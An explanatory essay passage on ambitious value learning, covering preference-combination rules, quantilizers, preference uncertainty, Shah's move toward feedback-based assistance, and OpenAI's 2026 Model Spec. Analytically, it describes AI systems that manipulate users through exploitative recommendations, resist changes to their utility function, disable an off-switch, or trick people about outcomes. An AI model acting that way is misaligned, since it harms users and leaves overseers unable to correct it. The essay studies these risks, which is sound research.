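*Acknowledging human preference types to support value learning* proposes rules for such conflicts. It distinguishes liking (experienced pleasure), wanting (the impulse that leads to action) and approving (judging that something fits one's goals or self-image). People can have any combination of the three. An addict may want a drug without liking or approving of it, while many people like and approve of a hobby but rarely feel moved to take it up. An AI could estimate liking from facial expressions, wanting from inverse reinforcement learning and approving from what people say. It would then put the three estimates on a common scale and combine them.

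The post compares three rules using the example of a dieter with a sweet tooth. The first uses only one score, such as wanting. The second adds up the squared distances of the three scores from 100 and picks the option with the smallest total. The third, which is more cautious, uses the lowest score if that is below −5, otherwise the approval score if that is below 0, and otherwise the average of all three. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

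| Outcome | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Wanting only | Squared distance from 100 | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | 9 | 8 | −8 | 8 | 28,409 | −8 |
| Sees sugar and resists | −6 | −7 | 8 | −7 | 31,149 | −7 |
| Never sees sugar | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 28,836 | 2 |

As in the post, the first two rules favour eating the sugar and the third favours keeping it out of sight. The second rule is meant to penalise unequal scores, but how strongly it does so depends on an arbitrary constant, so whoever chooses the constant decides how much the diet matters. If we measure the distance from 10 instead of 100, the totals become 329, 549 and 216, and the rule favours never seeing the sugar.

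Shah notes that the post does not test any of its rules on real problems. The post recommends choosing a rule case by case, for instance by asking people how they want their preferences combined. More modestly, it suggests that even without such a rule, the AI can treat disagreement among the three measures as a sign that it may have misread the person, and ask them.

### Asking people how they want to live first

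Another proposal came up in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that different life experiences would give a person different values, so observing someone in every possible simulated life could not produce one consistent utility function. Shah replied that if this is right, any attempt to find the true human utility function looks doomed. Dai then suggested a way to avoid the problem in two stages:

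- The AI first learns only how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. They might ask for a safe place to think, talk to others and study philosophy, with help from the AI but no strong pressure from it.
- The AI then works out what lives would meet those wishes, and learns the full utility function only from how people behave in them.

Shah answered that this still contains a mistake model, in which anything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this model was better than most and possibly good enough, but it could still be wrong. For example, people may say they want to be free from manipulation when they would be better off letting the AI argue with them about their values.

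Dai found this description a bit of a stretch, saying he was "almost certainly" mistaken about how to live. He wanted protection from manipulation only because he had no safe way to let an AI argue with him about values. Shah agreed that the mistake model was incorrect and would not lead to the true utility function, but thought the result might be close enough to that function for a great future.

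Under the proposal, people answer an easier question than what the whole future should look like, but the original difficulty remains. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, so the first answer may depend on how the AI asks. People will still make mistakes in the lives they choose. To learn from those lives, the AI needs a way to recognise the mistakes, or has to assume that people will have corrected them by then.

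### Looking inside the mind

Researchers could also look beyond behaviour to the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Alice is rational under both explanations, but they imply exactly opposite rewards.

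If we could read Alice's decision process, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. That would suggest she wants money. If it instead estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob. But either conclusion relies on knowing which part of the process represents "chance of winning", and that part isn't labeled in her brain.

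In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers its behaviour in every situation. White-box knowledge also covers the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, preferences and action selection.

A preference for simplicity works well for choosing among the many algorithms that can produce the same behaviour, but it doesn't help us label the parts of the algorithm. Suppose we require the labels to fit a diagram in which observations update beliefs and preferences, both of which feed into action selection. We can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and the diagram still fits. We can also shrink both parts until they only pass information along, and label everything else "action selection". This labelling is simpler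 because we don't need to specify where the real boundaries are, and it gives nearly the same useless answer as the planner that ignores reward.

Richer definitions of beliefs and preferences narrow the choice. If we add that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, we can no longer swap the two labels for most agents. We can also add that sudden changes of preference tend to accompany personal crises, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Armstrong hopes that a few such facts might be enough for an AI to find the rest of the structure, but allows that beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled to separate even with many examples.

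Armstrong's *Anchoring vs Taste* shows what knowledge of an agent's internal structure would add. It describes two agents that behave identically when pricing chocolate. In the first, an irrelevant number affects the price without passing through the agent's inner model, but the presence of nuts does pass through it. Armstrong therefore counts the number's effect as a bias and the taste for nuts as a preference. In the second, the number passes through the inner model and the presence of nuts doesn't, so he counts the number's effect as a preference and the taste for nuts as a bias. This gives researchers something to look for in a brain, but only if they accept that influences that bypass the inner model are mistakes.

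Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes a psychological account of human values. Defining preferences by choices ignores what happens inside a person. In one experiment, children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the other one. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats, but few people would conclude that these children wanted fewer treats.

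Sotala suggests that values are concepts the brain has attached good or bad feelings to, because it associates them with past rewards. These feelings spread from one concept to another. Someone who fears snakes may avoid the zoo, then become anxious about any situation that could lead to an invitation there. An AI could map a person's sources of reward and the feelings attached to their concepts, and use the map to predict what the person would value in new circumstances.

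The account also leaves open whether the anxiety about invitations in the snake example counts as a value. It arises in the same way as one, but most people would call it a problem to be treated. Sotala admits that the model does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires and is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. Its focus on liking over wanting is only a preliminary conjecture.

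A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post made the more basic objection that preferences may not correspond to any part of the mind, and may only be a summary that onlookers compute from many parts. One reply was that preferences are indeed a way of interpreting an agent, but might still be a natural one once well defined. Another commenter thought an AI would find the same concept useful. For example, if we know that each hockey team wants to score, we can easily predict what happens when the teams change ends. Armstrong answered that the concept may seem simple only to those who already understand minds as people do, and that researchers should test this.

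### Labels, and an AI that knows people's weaknesses

If neither behaviour nor brain structure supplies the labels, people have to. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare this to semi-supervised learning, where a system learns from a large dataset that people have only partly labelled. Each label acts as a normative assumption, for example that someone shouting insults is angry, or that moral values outweigh matters of taste. Nobody could write the full list by hand, so developers would have to add labels, see what the AI does and correct it. During this process, the AI would be learning how to influence people before it had learned what they want.

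Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated video recommender that picks from 1,000 videos every day, with the goal of getting each user to finish one. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's tastes, and five describe tricks such as cliffhangers, which work better on some users than on others. If *D* is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and *E* is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the user finishes the video with probability exp(−*D*² − *E*²). The user gains 10 − 100*D*² from watching, where zero is the value of doing something else. Tricks therefore keep people watching without benefiting them.

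A recommender given information about both users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 percent of videos, but left them about 2.4 points worse off per video. One that chose what suited each user best got them to finish 46 percent and left them about 3 points better off per video. Among the recommenders that aimed to increase viewing, the one that started with information about tastes alone did the least harm. The one that started with information about weaknesses alone did more harm than the one that started with neither. All of these recommenders became more alike as they learned from users' behaviour.

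The simulation assumes that users benefit only from recommendations that match their tastes, so the ranking is unsurprising. But the ranking does show a drawback of methods that learn people's biases first and then infer their values from them. These methods give an AI the more dangerous knowledge first. Even the recommender that knew users' tastes harmed them on balance, because it still aimed to increase viewing. Knowing what people want therefore protects them only if the AI also aims to provide it.

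### Can language models supply the assumptions?

People have written down a vast number of judgements about what others want and where they go wrong, and language models learn from this text. In 2017 Armstrong considered a similar procedure, which would apply machine learning to many human statements about values, along with statements about how reliable those statements are. Armstrong thought the result would be useful but would probably have "hideous edge case failures" if it were used to define human values.

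Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection in *New year, new research agenda post* (2022). A model that imitates what people write about values does not separate their values from the other products of their thinking. It might fail to endorse the steps to a cure for cancer, because people wouldn't know to endorse them. Steiner grants that careful questions might get better answers from such a model, but choosing the questions would require some idea of what the answers mean.

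The experiment by Horter and colleagues supports both sides. The language model gave useful judgements about which human choices were biased, but people still had to check its judgements against labelled examples.

Steiner argued in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) that an AI trained only to predict will come to describe people at a lower level than the one at which they have values, much as a biologist might describe cells instead of health. That worry seems weaker for a model trained on text, because the words it has to predict are already about health, promises and regret. A commenter objected that people with different brains learn each other's values, and that learning values may be only the ordinary problem of generalising well from examples.

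In reply, Steiner distinguished three meanings of generalising well. An AI might predict people's answers to familiar moral questions, predict their answers to new ones, or give better answers than the people who taught it. Ambitious value learning needs the third, which usually requires a model of the teachers' errors. The commenter thought an AI could do this by asking people about cases where plausible interpretations conflict. Steiner doubted that people would answer such questions well, because the cases would be unfamiliar to them too, and concern for their self-image can make them say foolish things about remote situations. Asking would still settle many ordinary misunderstandings, but the AI would need some other way to know which answers to trust.

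## Does a safe AI need the right utility function at all?

Many of the methods in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* clearly would not find a person's true utility function, if there is one. Shah thinks they are worth pursuing anyway, because they might find a utility function that is good enough. Researchers could also settle for a function that avoids disaster, have the AI optimise its function less hard, or keep the AI unsure which function is right.

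### A function that is good enough

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong argues that people have tried to make sense of human values too elegantly. A theory that counts only pleasure, for example, is tidy but ignores much of what people care about. Armstrong instead looks for an adequate function, which must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values. Any strong value, including a value about one's own values, must also strongly influence the function unless the person's other values strongly conflict with it.

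To build such a function, the AI considers statements about values that the person might accept. It weights each statement from 0 to 100 by how much the person accepts it, and scores it from −1 to 1 by how far it favours or rejects a particular reward. For each reward, it then multiplies each statement's weight by its score and adds up the products.

Armstrong's example is someone who likes bacon but wants to stay slim. Suppose "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 40, "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 60, and each fully favours its own reward. Always eating bacon then scores 40 and never eating it scores 60. If the person also accepts "I'm not worried about my weight" with a weight of 30, the AI subtracts 30 from the score for slimness, so eating bacon scores higher, 40 to 30. Armstrong doesn't let this subtraction go below zero, because someone who doesn't care about being slim does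 not therefore want to be fat.

People have no settled view on many questions, and the view they eventually form may depend on who explains the question. In the same example, the person might reject liposuction if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by" and accept it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong would have the AI average the weights the person would give in possible futures where they have thought about the matter without undue influence from the AI. The result depends on which futures count, which Armstrong calls a critical open problem.

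Averaging can also produce a function that is certain to be wrong. If a value will end up with a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, the AI uses 5. If the person also wants to agree with the AI's function, the AI has a reason to steer them towards 5. Other people would reject any function an AI computed for them, because they dislike being told what they want.

Armstrong's method does not avoid the impossibility result, because the AI can find the weights only with the right normative assumptions, for example that sadness about gaining weight shows a wish to be slim. The first condition for adequacy also refers to the person's current values, so checking it requires some knowledge of them. That may still be easier, since recognising a disaster probably takes less knowledge than ranking all the good futures.

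### Optimising less hard

An adequate function will still be wrong in places, and an AI that searches for the highest score may find those places. Shah's main example of a milder approach is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*.

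Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which would be a disaster, so they choose the disastrous plan with probability 0.001. If *q* is 0.1, the AI picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores. In the worst case, a mistake in the utility function puts the disastrous plan among those 100, and the AI chooses it with probability 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01. A maximiser would choose the disastrous plan every time if it had the highest score.

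In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as the trusted distribution to take any given action. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of an action drawn at random from that distribution. The table shows the worst case for the 1,000 plans, for one decision and for 100 independent decisions of the same kind.

| Fraction *q* | Plans the AI picks from | Chance of disaster in one decision | Chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions |
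|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the person) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 (takes the top plan) | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The bound holds for any utility function, even the exact reverse of the person's values. All of the protection comes from the trusted distribution, and the utility function only determines how useful the AI is. This makes the method attractive when nobody can be sure that they have inferred the right values. But if people often do something harmful, a quantilizer may do it up to 1/*q* times as often. The bound is also little help when a single disaster would be unacceptable, or when the AI makes many decisions. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

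The bound also assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only make things worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the guarantee disappears if the omissions can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose half of a person's actions have hidden benefits of 100 and the other half have hidden harms of 100, so that the hidden effects average zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might select only the harmful half. In that setting, only copying the person has a guarantee.

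Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that only partly matched what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and an AI that maximised this score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat simple imitation of the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only with *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks that approximated the ideal method from a limited number of demonstrations, which may explain the gap, but a real system would have to approximate too.

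A quantilizer suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. Making *q* smaller allows more improvement but weakens the protection. This tradeoff again raises Shah's worry that economic incentives will push people towards unsafe methods if safe ones are not competitive. Shah later described mild optimisation as a way of aiming for outcomes that aren't catastrophic, but that does not settle how to get good ones.

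### Keeping the AI uncertain

An AI could also assign probabilities to many utility functions instead of committing to one. Shah argues that this does not solve the original problem. Once the AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it would maximise the average of the remaining functions, weighted by their probabilities. That average is itself a single utility function, which may be wrong.

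Suppose R gives 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and the AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to R and 0.1 to its negative, −R. The average is 0.9R − 0.1R = 0.8R. Maximising 0.8R leads to the same choices as maximising R, so the AI serves tea, just as it would if it were certain of R. If it had assigned 0.4 to R and 0.6 to −R, the average would be −0.2R and it would serve coffee.

Watching the person cannot correct the starting probabilities, because both explanations predict tea and the odds stay at nine to one. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this to a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could separate the two theories, which hardly matters in physics because both give the same predictions, but an AI learning values acts on whichever theory it finds more probable. The prior therefore determines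 what the AI does, and a prior that favours R is a normative assumption.

Shah does think uncertainty helps in other ways. An AI that knows it may be wrong has a reason to ask questions and keep learning, whereas an AI with a fixed utility function has a reason to stop people from changing that function. An uncertain AI may also have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an action is worth +10 to Alice with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the AI lets Alice decide, and she allows the action only when it is good for her, the average is 6, so the AI does best by deferring to her.

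This too depends on a model of Alice's mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice 40 percent of the time, leaving the decision to her is worth only 2, the same as acting. If she errs more often, the AI does better to ignore her. If the AI believed she was a minimiser, it would take her reaching for the switch as evidence that the action was good. Shah adds that an AI might disable the switch, finish learning and then optimise whatever it has learned. This would go badly if the true utility function was never among the candidates.

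### Shah's change of view

Shah was already moving away from the whole approach when the post appeared. In a comment under it, Wei Dai asked whether an AI could understand that the values it learns are "interim" values, which people hold while they are still working out what they really want. Shah thought uncertainty, combined with a prior that people make systematic mistakes, might be enough, but leaned towards the view that "expected explicit utility maximizers are the wrong framework to use". Shah objected to an AI that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it, not to utility functions as such. Shah pointed to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot work together to optimise something the person cares about and the robot has to learn.

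A month later, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah considered it settled that people should not infer a utility function from behaviour and optimise it forever. The future will raise questions that present values don't answer. For example, most people who believe in equality think everyone should have one vote, but if people could copy themselves as software, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. Updating the function over time would help, though the AI might resist the updates or make irreversible plans before they came. Shah preferred AI that does what people want now and changes along with them.

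Shah concluded the sequence in February 2019 by challenging the argument that had made ambitious value learning seem necessary. According to that argument, people could exploit any agent that does not maximise expected utility. A superintelligent AI would leave no such openings, so it must be a maximiser, and people can choose only its utility function. Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an AI is a utility maximiser in this sense does not help predict how it will behave. It does not follow mathematically that people must build AI that pursues fixed goals, though they may well do so, and the classic dangers would then apply. Shah presented these strong claims as impressions and expected many researchers to disagree.

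Shah's alternative relies on continual human feedback. Nobody can foresee every change in the world, so to produce good outcomes over the long term, an AI needs new information from people, or from something else known to share their values. Ambitious value learning does not clearly provide for this. But feedback is also human behaviour, and an AI has to assume something about how it relates to what people want. Shah therefore advised asking, for every safe AI proposal, how the system interprets its feedback. The impossibility result still applies to these systems, although people who keep giving feedback have more chances to notice that the AI has misinterpreted them.

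By 2020 Shah no longer agreed with the original reason for trying to learn human biases. Shah told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that the 2019 experiment might not matter at all for making very capable AI safe. Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work. Shah also mostly agreed with Filan that Boltzmann-rationality is a reasonable model when nobody knows a person's biases, but still expected it to misread systematic mistakes as preferences.

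Shah hoped instead for AI that tries to help. If asked to design a city, such an AI might read books on planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. It would learn much less than a fifth of what it needed to know from watching people's behaviour. Filan thought it would be easier to make an AI safe for one defined task, because people can more easily check whether a city is good than whether their lives have improved. Shah answered that people who hire personal assistants can generally tell whether the assistants help. Filan suspected this was because employers give assistants specific tasks. Shah admitted that an AI might trick someone into thinking their life had improved, but said it could also trick them into thinking a city was good.

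### Why researchers might still pursue it

Even a helpful assistant has to infer what people want. Shah accepted in the interview that better methods of inference would be valuable, and that such an AI would have to account for human biases at some point. Feedback works only if the AI doesn't manipulate the people who give it. Wei Dai suggested that an AI able to tell manipulation from honest discussion would be only a small step from one that could actively help people reason about their values. If Dai is right, relying on feedback only postpones much of the difficult work.

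Armstrong continued to work towards an adequate utility function. Under his research agenda, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inference, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining preferences. This work would matter most if developers built AI that maximises an explicit function, which Shah agreed would be dangerous.

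### What OpenAI assumes about instructions

Today's developers face a practical version of the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. It says models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets.

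This assumes that people usually know what they want and say roughly what they mean, so someone who asks for tea probably wants tea. Shah listed assumptions of this kind, about how behaviour relates to preferences, in 2018. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for mistakes. Suppose the graduate student from the earlier example asks an assistant to set aside two weeks for a paper, and the assistant remembers that the last three papers took four weeks each. Following the instruction literally would repeat the planning fallacy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The assistant still has to judge whether the student has underestimated the work or has a reason to expect this paper to go faster, but it can ask,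 which an AI that only observes behaviour cannot do.

Instructions also come from more than one source. Developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the limits of both. A "chain of command" determines which instruction applies when they conflict. A developer's instruction may have authority yet be poor evidence of what the user values. For instance, a developer who wants people to watch more videos may ask for something that viewers would not choose on reflection.

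OpenAI's approach requires much less than ambitious value learning, since a person can correct a model that misunderstands a request. That safeguard weakens as models take actions that are harder to undo. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, which he thought solid. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.
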